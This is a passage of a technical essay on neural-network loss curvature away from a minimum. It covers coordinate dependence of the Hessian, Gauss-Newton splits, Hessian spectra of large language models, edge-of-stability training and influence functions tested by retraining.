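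*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling arguments against Hessian-based sharpness apply equally to gradients, since rescaling changes them too. The predicted loss drop ½gᵀH⁻¹g, however, stays the same under any linear change of coordinates, because the effects on g and H cancel. They do not cancel under a nonlinear change such as w₂ = u², which turns the flat part of the example into 0.05u⁴. At u = 1, the predicted drop is then 0.033, whereas the true drop is 0.05.

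### Fixing a metric

Differential geometry offers a repair. A metric is a rule that assigns a length to every small change in the weights. Once one has chosen a metric, one can subtract the part of the second derivative that comes from bent coordinates:

∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼgₖ.

The numbers Γ, called Christoffel symbols, follow from how the metric varies from place to place. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) gives this as the explicit formula for numerical work. With a single weight, let m(u) be the squared length of a unit step in u. Then Γ = m′/(2m). If lengths are ordinary distances in w, so that m = (dw/du)², the three versions of L = w now agree:

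| Coordinate | Slope | Second derivative | Γ | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u, with w = u² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u, with w = √u | ½ | −¼ | −½ | 0 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the corrected Hessian loses the troublesome gradient term at any weights, even where the gradient is non-zero. Multiplying this Hessian by the inverse of the metric gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, trace and determinant are the same in every coordinate system. The researchers add that standard automatic-differentiation software does not compute the correction.

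The repair makes the answer reproducible, but the answer still depends on the chosen metric. If one measures length in u, where w = u², instead of in w, the curvature of L = w at w = 1 is 2 in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that any metric gives this consistency, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer one metric over another.

Networks in which many weight settings give the same function also need the correction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats all equivalent settings as a single point. It shows that holding the redundant weights fixed and taking ordinary second derivatives with respect to the rest generally gives the wrong curvature, because the metric on the space of these points contributes a Christoffel term.

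### Away from a stationary point, any loss can be made linear

The dependence on coordinates goes further than a few awkward examples. Wherever the gradient is non-zero, there are local coordinates in which the loss is exactly linear. To construct them, pick a weight with a non-zero slope, say w₁, and define

y₁ = L(w), y₂ = w₂, …, y_d = w_d.

The matrix of first derivatives of y with respect to w has determinant ∂L/∂w₁, which is not zero. If the loss is smooth, the y's are therefore valid coordinates near the checkpoint, by the inverse function theorem. In these coordinates the loss is y₁, so its gradient is (1, 0, …, 0) and all its second and higher derivatives are zero. In the two-weight example, y₁ = 2w₁² + 0.05w₂² and y₂ = w₂ are valid coordinates wherever w₁ is positive.

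If an image classifier and a language model have the same number of weights, the same loss value and non-zero gradients, suitable coordinates make their loss functions identical near their checkpoints. Any quantity that depends only on the loss near the checkpoint, and not on the choice of coordinates, is therefore equal for both and carries no information beyond the value of the loss.

This argument fails at a minimum of the loss, because no smooth change of coordinates can turn w² into a linear function or into w⁴. The learning coefficient, which is the same in all smooth coordinate systems, is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. Around a non-stationary point, however, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's loss shrinks in proportion to ε for any network.

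The ordinary Hessian is still useful away from a minimum because gradient descent measures its steps in the weights as given, not in coordinates built from the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues in the given weights help predict whether a step size is stable. But this prediction depends on the optimiser as well as the loss. Adam rescales each weight's step, which amounts to using a different metric. When Kristiadi and colleagues accounted for that metric, they found that Adam reached much sharper minima than SGD.

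### What a useful measurement has to add

Away from a stationary point, a measurement is informative only if it combines the loss with a metric, a length scale, another objective or the training path.

Measuring at a length scale means using changes in loss over a finite distance instead of derivatives at a point, but it still requires a metric to define that distance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) combines a metric with a length scale. It uses a Hessian adapted to the size of the weights, as well as finite-scale versions computed by perturbing the weights and recomputing the loss. It reports that the infinitesimal and finite-scale versions can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation.

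The effect of a non-zero gradient also depends on how one summarises the perturbations. In the two-weight example, independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s in each weight raises the average loss by 2.05s² at both the checkpoint and the minimum, because the uphill and downhill effects of the slope cancel. But the largest rise within a radius of 0.1 is 0.020 at the minimum and 0.061 at the checkpoint, where most of it comes from the slope. A worst-case sharpness measure can therefore be large merely because training has not finished.

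Changing the objective can make the checkpoint stationary. Subtracting the slope term gᵀ(w′ − w) from the loss L(w′), where w is the checkpoint and w′ the variable, leaves a function with the same Hessian and no gradient at w. The curvature then describes the altered objective, so one has to justify using that objective for the original question. Adding a pull towards the checkpoint, (ρ/2)‖w′ − w‖², does not make the checkpoint stationary. It is equivalent to damping and changes the Newton shift to −(H + ρI)⁻¹g. With ρ = 1, the shift in the example goes from (−0.1, −1) to (−0.08, −0.09). Damping hides most of the displacement in the flat direction, but the gradient at the checkpoint is still (0.4, 0.1).

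A record of the gradients and step sizes used during training adds a different kind of information to a local measurement, because it describes the path the weights took to the checkpoint. Using this record does not require the checkpoint to be a stationary point. Some attribution methods work this way.

### The Gauss-Newton split

The Gauss-Newton matrix G adds information of yet another kind, namely the network's outputs. For training example i, let fᵢ be the outputs, Jᵢ their first derivatives with respect to the weights, rᵢ the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Cᵢ the second derivatives. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the Hessian as

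H = (1/n) Σᵢ [JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + Σⱼ rᵢⱼ∇²fᵢⱼ].

The first part is G. The second is called the residual term because, for squared error, rᵢ is the prediction minus the target. The gradient, g = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀrᵢ, contains the same residuals.

If the network fits every example perfectly, all the residuals are zero, and both the gradient and the residual term vanish. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) notes that G then equals the Hessian, and that G is a good approximation when the residuals are small. With cross-entropy and finite weights, the residuals can become small but never reach zero. A zero gradient alone does not guarantee that the residual term vanishes, because residuals from different examples can cancel in g without cancelling in the residual term. The residual term also vanishes if the network is linear in its weights, whatever the gradient.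 For the population loss, it vanishes when the network predicts the true average outcome, or the true class probabilities, for every input, because the residuals then average to zero at each input.

Dropping the residual term removes negative eigenvalues for a simple reason. For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average of (Jᵢv)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢv), and each of these is at least zero when the loss is convex in the outputs. A network with two weights, the output w₁w₂ and a target of 1 shows the effect. Its squared-error loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². At (0.5, 0.5) the residual is −0.75 and the curvatures are:

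| Direction | Hessian | Gauss-Newton | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| (1, −1) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

G has no negative eigenvalue, but it also lacks the Hessian's positive curvature along (1, −1), so Martens warns that G is not an upper bound on the Hessian. The example also contradicts a remark in the same paper that the two matrices coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists. With an input of 1 and a positive first-layer weight, a two-layer ReLU network computes w₁w₂. The product of weights from different layers adds curvature even though the ReLU itself adds none there.

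The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−0.375, −0.375) whichever matrix one uses. Martens keeps it in the quadratic model built from G, so when G is invertible, the model's minimum is at −G⁻¹g from the current weights. Here G has no inverse, but the gradient lies along (1, 1), and in that direction the model has a minimum at (1.25, 1.25), with a predicted loss of zero. The true loss there is 0.16, down from 0.28, because the step overshoots the real minimum at (1, 1). Using G thus replaces a step that leads uphill with a usable one, but the checkpoint is no closer to a stationary point.

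G avoids the extra gradient term under a change of coordinates because it contains only first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For L = w, with w as the output, G is zero in all three coordinate systems, and the spurious values of 2 and −¼ come entirely from the residual term. This is consistent with the straightening argument because G depends on both the loss and where we divide the network from the loss. Martens describes the usual example, the softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Counting it as part of the loss gives a matrix slightly closer to the Hessian than counting it as part of the network.

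Roy and colleagues use G to measure distance between networks. For squared error, εᵀGε is proportional to the total squared change in the training outputs caused by a small change ε in the weights. In networks with more weights than the data can determine, some weight changes leave all these outputs the same, so they have zero length under G, and G has no inverse. Damping restores the inverse by adding ρI to G, but ρI does not change with the coordinates as G does. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, damping therefore breaks G's automatic consistency across coordinate systems, and keeping only the diagonal of G limits that consistency to coordinate changes that treat each weight separately.

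## Hessian spectra measured during training

The Hessian has eigenvalues at any checkpoint, but away from a stationary point they don't give the shape of a basin or a reliable count of the dimensions the model uses. Even if all the eigenvalues are positive, the checkpoint may not be at a minimum. In the two-weight example, both eigenvalues are positive everywhere, including at (0.1, 1), where training stopped early.

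### Estimating a spectrum without storing the Hessian

Since the full Hessian of a large network is too big to store, researchers work with Hessian-vector products Hv instead. Hv is the gradient of the single number gᵀv with v held fixed, and automatic differentiation can compute it at the cost of a few ordinary gradients. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that this often fails for large language models, because their fast attention code typically lacks second derivatives. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* avoids the problem by subtracting two gradients taken a small distance t on either side of the checkpoint:

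Hv ≈ [∇L(w + tv) − ∇L(w − tv)] / (2t).

A large finite-difference step t makes the curvature estimate less accurate, with an error that grows as t², while a small t magnifies rounding errors, which grow as ‖g‖/t. Even with the best t, the error grows as ‖g‖^(2/3), so a non-zero gradient affects the numerical accuracy of the spectrum as well as its meaning. The choice of t can also change what a plot shows. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, isolated large eigenvalues were clear for t between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

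The Lanczos algorithm uses these products to estimate the spectrum of H. It starts from a random unit vector. Each round multiplies the latest vector by H, subtracts the part along earlier vectors, and rescales the remainder to length one. After m rounds, H restricted to the first m vectors is a small m × m matrix, whose eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of H. Each Ritz value also has a weight, which estimates the share of all eigenvalues near it. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages these estimates over several random starts.

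Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute the spectrum exactly. With ten random starting vectors and 90 rounds for each, the total absolute difference between the estimated and exact smoothed densities was 0.0012. Fewer rounds give a coarser estimate, because m rounds reproduce only the first 2m − 1 moments of the spectrum as weighted by each starting vector.

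Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors gradually lose orthogonality, and the algorithm then finds duplicates of the same eigenvalue, called "ghosts". *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, which requires storing them all. Without this step, Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found several ghosts after only 25 rounds in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and so often stopped at ten rounds for the largest models.

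### How small samples create negative eigenvalues

Researchers usually compute the Hessian on a sample of the data, and sampling error tends to push zero eigenvalues below zero. Suppose the full-data Hessian is diag(1, 0), as at a minimum with one flat direction, and the sample changes the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.1. The eigenvalues become about 1.01 and −0.01. An error of −0.1 gives the same eigenvalues, so averaging them over samples does not remove the negative one.

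Tiny errors in the entries of a large matrix can add up to much larger errors in its eigenvalues. If a P × P matrix of zeros has independent errors of standard deviation σ added to its entries, its eigenvalues spread from about −2σ√P to 2σ√P. For a network with ten billion weights (P = 10¹⁰) and σ = 10⁻⁷, that range is ±0.02. Granziol mentions this model but notes that it is realistic only if σ depends on P.

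A practical check is to enlarge the sample. Granziol did this with Pythia-12B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when more of the Pile was used. A larger sample of Wikipedia text shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. Granziol says the model was not trained on this text, which would explain the difference, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports that using 30 times as much Pile text hardly changed the spectrum of the much smaller Pythia-160M. A sample that is large enough for one model may therefore be too small for another.

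### The first measurements along training

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, compared spectra before and after training and found a bulk of eigenvalues around zero and a few large outliers scattered away from it. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) defines these parts by how they look in a histogram, where the bulk seems to follow a continuous distribution and each outlier stands apart from all other eigenvalues. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes in the task. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk on the architecture.

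According to *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), earlier studies measured networks with only thousands of weights, in one case with two hidden layers of 30 units each, and it was unclear whether the pattern they found would hold in networks thousands of times larger. Ghorbani and colleagues then measured networks with between 460,000 and more than 10 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and confirmed many but not all of the earlier observations. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at the start of training but disappeared within the first 1% of training steps.

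They also found that outliers appeared quickly in networks without batch normalisation, a layer type that standardises signals across a batch, and that the gradient was concentrated in the outliers' directions. Both effects almost vanished with batch normalisation.

Some negative curvature remains, however. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) studied a LeNet, an early type of image classifier, with 3.3 million weights trained on handwritten digits. They searched along each eigenvector for the largest drop in loss. The largest drops came from directions of negative curvature and stayed about the same size throughout training, while the drops in directions of positive curvature shrank. The drops in positive directions still added up to more because there were far more of those directions.

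The quadratic approximation was accurate along the most positive direction but quickly became inaccurate along the most negative one. The best step size was about 1/h for a positive eigenvalue h, but seemed unrelated to the eigenvalue when it was negative. The negative directions were also unstable. The most negative direction at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps. These results come from one architecture and cover only the most extreme eigenvalues, fewer than 0.01% of the total.

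Negative eigenvalues late in training need not mean that the network is stuck near a saddle. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) explains them with a valley whose floor has zero loss everywhere but whose walls vary in steepness. As an example, take

ℓ(x, y) = ½(2 + cos y)x².

At (0.1, 0) the loss is 0.015, the curvature across the valley is 3, and the curvature along it is −0.005. Moving along the valley to y = π would lower the loss to 0.005, while moving x to zero would lower the loss to zero and eliminate the negative eigenvalue. The loss and the negative eigenvalue shrink together because both are proportional to x². The paper predicted that the negative eigenvalues would be proportional to the training loss on average, and it measured a linear relationship between the loss and the sum of the negative eigenvalues.

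The Gauss-Newton split helps to explain this, because the negative curvature in the valley comes entirely from the residual term, which shrinks as the fit improves. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) reports similar findings in real classifiers, where the outliers came from the Gauss-Newton part and most of the bulk's energy came from the rest of the Hessian. The bulk is therefore the part of the spectrum most likely to change as the fit improves.

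### The edge of stability

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, often called the sharpness, depends strongly on the optimiser. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η, where η is the step size, and they call this rise progressive sharpening. Above 2/η, gradient descent diverges on a quadratic. In a VGG image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough that the sharpness never reached this limit, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

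With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reaches 2/η. In one experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the step size η was 0.01, so 2/η was 200. After the sharpness crossed this value, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude. The loss spiked after about 215 steps, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability.

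Changing the step size during training shows that the limit holds the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. One checkpoint of a network can therefore be 50% sharper than another trained on the same data because of the step size alone, so the lower sharpness should not be read as a property of the task or as evidence of a better solution.

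Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead, lowers it to about 1.36/η for the same β. In the experiments, the sharpness levelled off at the limit for the method used. It still depends on the step size at convergence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that networks trained in this regime by gradient descent without momentum end with a sharpness just below 2/η.

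Sharpness can depart from 2/η, where η is the step size. With cross-entropy loss, it typically drops at the end of training, because the loss has less curvature with respect to the network's outputs once the predictions are confident. Wider networks sharpen less. With small random batches, sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, although step size and batch size still influence it strongly. For most practical training runs, 2/η is therefore a useful reference point but does not predict the sharpness.

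### Language models in mid-training

Kalra and colleagues replaced the eigenvalue computation with a cheaper test. They take the update that the optimiser is about to make and find the smallest step size η_c at which it would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is then 2/η_c. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss, without any second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic along an update direction u, where the step is −ηu, the critical sharpness equals

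uᵀHu / uᵀg.

For plain gradient descent, the update direction u is the gradient g, and the curvature along it, gᵀHg / gᵀg, is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues weighted by the squared components of g along the corresponding eigenvectors. It therefore can't exceed the largest eigenvalue. At a stationary point it becomes 0/0, so it is one of the few curvature measures that work only away from an optimum.

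The two-weight example shows how much critical sharpness depends on the gradient. At (0.1, 1) it is 3.77, close to the largest eigenvalue of 4. After one step of size 0.25 it is 0.1, even though the Hessian is unchanged, because the remaining gradient lies entirely in the flat direction. In image-classification experiments, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early in full-batch training while the largest eigenvalue was already rising.

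For Adam, the relevant curvature matrix is the preconditioned Hessian P^(−½)HP^(−½), where P is the diagonal matrix by which Adam divides its steps. With weight decay of strength κ, Kalra and colleagues derive the stability limit

(2/η − κ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9 this is about 38/η. In small transformers trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the largest preconditioned eigenvalue followed the limit. It fell during warmup, stayed level during the constant phase and rose when the step size decayed. Critical sharpness showed the same trends.

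Kalra and colleagues then applied the test to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose throughout both stages. This is the best direct evidence on curvature at unfinished checkpoints of a realistic language model, but the rise may be due to the step size rather than to learning. The step size was falling throughout this period, which raised the limit on sharpness, and they expected sharpness to rise with the limit. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one therefore mixes the effects of more training and a smaller step size. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a related trade-off, in which noisier training tends to find wider basins and less noisy training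 finds deeper ones with lower loss.

Measured sharpness also depends on which loss is used. Kalra and colleagues took an update computed on one mix of data and measured how far OLMo-2 could follow it before the loss on different data rose. For an update based mostly on mathematics, the critical sharpness of the original web-text loss was about ten times that of the other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed when web text made up around 70% of the mix. In fine-tuning runs, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60% web text. This agreement is a useful test of the measure, which doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of either loss.

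Full spectra of the largest models are harder to interpret. Granziol applied ten rounds of Lanczos to a 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's larger reasoning model. On a quarter of the WikiText sample, the Ritz values ranged from −82,222 to 21,408, with nearly all the spectral weight on a single value near zero. Granziol calls the large negative values strange for a trained model, since they suggest directions in which the loss could fall steeply. If the quadratic approximation held, a step of 0.001 along the most negative direction would lower the loss by 0.04 through curvature alone. Nobody tested that step, and the LeNet results suggest that the approximation may fail within a short distance along that direction.

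The weight of each Ritz value gives a partial check on whether it reflects real eigenvalues. With a random starting vector, each of the 70 billion eigenvalues should have a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The most negative Ritz value had a weight of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is consistent with one or two real directions. But on the news text, one large negative value had a weight of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it may well be a numerical artefact. Both runs used a single random start. As with OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, training last minimised a different loss from the one measured on these texts.

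The same spectrum shows why counting dimensions is difficult. The Ritz value near zero was 0.0145 on WikiText and 0.0000011 on the news text. Ten rounds cannot separate billions of exactly flat directions from billions of slightly curved ones, and the count depends on the cutoff chosen between flat and curved.

### Making the checkpoint an optimum by construction

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs, want to find weight changes that leave those outputs the same. The training loss is poorly suited to this at an unfinished checkpoint. It has a slope there, and two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore replace it with a behavioural loss, which compares the network with its own outputs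 at the checkpoint. With w as the checkpoint, w′ as the variable weights, and a factor of ½ added for convenience, it is

L_B(w′) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(w′) − fᵢ(w)‖².

This is zero at w′ = w and can't be negative anywhere, so every checkpoint is a global minimum of its own behavioural loss. Differentiating twice gives

∇²L_B(w′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [JᵢᵀJᵢ + Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ(w′) − fᵢⱼ(w))∇²fᵢⱼ].

At the checkpoint, the differences in the second term are all zero, which leaves only the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ, the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error.

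For a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest comparing predicted probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. At the checkpoint, this divergence has zero slope in the outputs and second derivative diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities the model predicts there. Cross-entropy with the true labels has the same second derivative at the checkpoint, because the label affects only its slope. The Hessian of this behavioural loss at the checkpoint is therefore exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix of the training loss.

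The behavioural loss does not depend on the labels. In the earlier network with output w₁w₂, the behavioural loss at (0.5, 0.5) is ½(w₁w₂ − 0.25)². Changing the target from 1 to −3 would change the training gradient and the residual term but not the behavioural Hessian. The behavioural Hessian can therefore show which weight changes affect the outputs, but not whether those changes would improve the model.

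Bushnaq and colleagues use the Hessian's zero eigenvalues to find redundancy inside a network. If two neurons always have equal activations on the dataset, then for any neuron in the next layer, raising the weight from one and lowering the weight from the other by the same amount leaves the network's outputs on that dataset unchanged. Zero eigenvalues can also come from linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer, or from ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs. Moving the weights along an eigenvector with zero eigenvalue may still change the outputs, though, because of higher-order terms.

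In practice, few activations match exactly, so one has to choose how large a change in the outputs to ignore. For small c, the loss c²w² + w⁴ looks quartic if the tolerance is well above c⁴ and quadratic if it is well below. (The paper prints the threshold as c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.) Bushnaq and colleagues don't settle on a tolerance, but suggest the variation between training runs with different random seeds as one possible guide. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for a different kind of redundancy, in which directions in the weights are unnecessary on some inputs but needed on others.

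### Memorisation in flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a related curvature matrix to separate memorised text from more general abilities. They approximated it with K-FAC, which estimates the curvature for one weight matrix from two smaller matrices. One describes how the activations entering the layer vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its output vary together. They computed the gradients with labels sampled from the model's predictions instead of the true next tokens.

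Sampling labels from the model's own predictions makes the checkpoint a stationary point, as the behavioural loss does. The average gradient of the log-probability under those predictions is Σ p(y)∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y), which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the average outer product of these gradients is again the Gauss-Newton matrix, which K-FAC approximates. The method therefore doesn't depend on whether training had finished.

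The loss on a single memorised example tends to curve sharply, but in directions particular to that example. These directions look flat when curvature is averaged over a dataset, while directions that many inputs share remain curved. Merullo and colleagues tested this idea on OLMo-2 7B by removing the flattest components from three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The table compares their edit with BalancedSubnet, which needs examples of the text it is meant to remove, and with a version that ranks components by the weights' singular values instead of curvature.

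| Edit of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages still recited | Famous quotes still recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so all three edits did some damage. K-FAC generalised much better than BalancedSubnet to quotes that neither had targeted, but barely better than the edit without curvature. The evidence for using curvature is stronger in the 1-billion-weight model, where 27.7% of the quotes remained after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% remained after the singular-value edit. It is also stronger in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, where K-FAC reduced recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%. Validation accuracy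 after the singular-value edit was 67.8%.

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The 7B model kept 95–106% of its score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with the source text, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. Flat directions therefore contain more than memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these directions may hold precise, specialised mechanisms, and that numerical errors may affect estimates of the smallest eigenvalues.

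K-FAC also ignores curvature that links different layers. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* tested this kind of simplification on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. It multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian and by its separate layer blocks, and the average relative error between the results was 0.94. The simplification may therefore be too inaccurate for uses that need the whole matrix, such as computing influence functions. The error matters less for Merullo and colleagues, who changed only three layers and judged the result by the model's behaviour.

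### What each correction keeps

One could also keep only the Hessian's curvature at right angles to the gradient, or fix a metric, as with Adam's preconditioner. The network w₁w₂ at (0.5, 0.5), with a target of 1, shows how much the results differ. The last row is for the case where Adam's running averages have settled at the current gradient, so that Adam divides each weight's step by 0.375.

| Curvature used | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) | What it leaves out |
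|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hessian | −0.25 | 0.75 | Nothing |
| Gauss-Newton | 0.5 | 0 | The residual term |
| Behavioural loss | 0.5 | 0 | The residual term, the slope and the target |
| Gradient direction removed | – | 0.75 | All curvature along the gradient |
| Adam's metric | −0.67 | 2.0 | Nothing, but it rescales the eigenvalues |

The behavioural loss has the same curvature as the Gauss-Newton matrix, but its gradient is zero at the checkpoint, so it predicts no improvement from changing the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix is usually used with the training gradient, which still points towards better weights.

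In this example, removing the gradient direction keeps only curvature from the residual term, which the other two procedures discard. In the two-weight quadratic at (0.1, 1), it leaves a curvature of 0.33, although the true eigenvalues are 4 and 0.1. The gradient there lies mostly in the steep direction, so removing that component removes most of the steep curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues found that gradients concentrate in outlier directions, which suggests that the same would happen in many real networks without batch normalisation. The remaining curvature still depends on the coordinates.

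A fixed metric that matches the optimiser is the natural choice for questions about step size. But a positive rescaling such as Adam's can't change the number of negative eigenvalues or make the gradient zero, so testing for a minimum still requires the training gradient and either the plain or the rescaled Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian of the behavioural loss can't replace the training Hessian in this test, because neither can have a negative eigenvalue at the checkpoint, even when the checkpoint is a saddle of the training loss.

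## Influence functions tested by retraining

The natural way to test an influence function is to retrain the network without the example and compare the actual change with the predicted one. The derivation leaves out two terms that depend on the gradient, so we have some idea of what to expect when training stops short of a minimum.

### Splitting the Newton step

Koh and Liang treat this case in an appendix. They start at a checkpoint with gradient g, give the example z a little extra weight ε, and take a single Newton step. Let g_z and H_z be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on z alone. The extra weight changes the gradient to g + εg_z and the Hessian to H + εH_z, so the step is

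−(H + εH_z)⁻¹(g + εg_z).

For small ε this expands to

−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹g_z + εH⁻¹H_zH⁻¹g,

plus terms in ε² and higher. The first term is the Newton shift, which is the same for every example. The second is ε times the usual influence. Koh and Liang ignore the third, a cross term that combines the curvature of one example with the gradient of the whole loss.

The cross term is proportional to ε, just as the influence is, so a small ε does not make it negligible. To see its effect, write s = −H⁻¹g for the Newton shift and combine the two terms that contain ε:

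−εH⁻¹(g_z + H_z s).

The bracket is a first-order estimate of the example's gradient at the stationary point of the quadratic approximation, whereas the usual formula uses the gradient at the checkpoint. Dropping the cross term is therefore safe when the example's gradient hardly changes between the two points, that is, when H_z s is small compared with g_z. At the same checkpoint, this condition can hold for an example with a large gradient and fail for one that the network already fits well.

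If every example has the same curvature, the cross term is the same for all of them and doesn't change their ranking. In the earlier one-weight example, the training numbers average 5 and each has a curvature of 1. If training stops at w = 6, the computed influence of 14 is 8 instead of 9, and that of 5.5 is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Every score is too low by 1, so the ranking is right but the score for 5.5 has the wrong sign.

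The ranking can also change when examples have different curvatures. With H = 1 and s = −0.5, an example with gradient 2 and curvature 3 ranks above one with gradient 1 and curvature 0.5 at the checkpoint. At the stationary point, their gradients are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second example ranks higher.

### Scores that should average to zero

At a loss minimum, the influences of the training examples average to zero because their gradients do. At any other checkpoint, the gradients average to g, so the influences average to −H⁻¹g, which is (−0.1, −1) in the two-weight example at (0.1, 1). Including the cross term makes the average zero again, because the per-example Hessians H_z average to H and g + Hs = 0.

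Suppose one training example's loss in this problem equals the average loss, 2w₁² + 0.05w₂². Giving the example more weight multiplies the whole loss by 1 + ε, which cannot move the minimum. The example's influence should therefore be zero, but the formula gives (−0.1, −1). With 100 examples in the dataset, the formula predicts that removing this one would move the weights by (0.001, 0.01), away from the minimum.

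The average influence could be used to check a real checkpoint with little compute, since it needs only the full gradient and one more product with the inverse. But damping makes the check less sensitive, because it shrinks the average just as it shrinks the Newton shift.

### The first retraining tests

Koh and Liang tested the formula on an unconverged network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After 500,000 steps the Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. Another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12, which confirmed that the network had not converged. For each of the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image, they removed that image alone and continued training from the checkpoint for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had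 a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

The test was easier to pass than it looks. Adding a constant to all the actual changes leaves a correlation the same, so a correlation can't be used to detect a shift that every retraining run shares. Images with a high predicted influence also tend to have large gradients, and the cross term matters least when gradients are large.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made similar comparisons on many more networks and found much lower correlations in most. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. They trained the networks for 60,000 full-batch steps. The rank correlation between predictions and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from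 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it.

An inaccurate solver cannot explain results obtained with an exact inverse. But unfinished training might explain the effect of weight decay, because without weight decay, a classifier that fits its data perfectly may have no finite minimum, however long it is trained.

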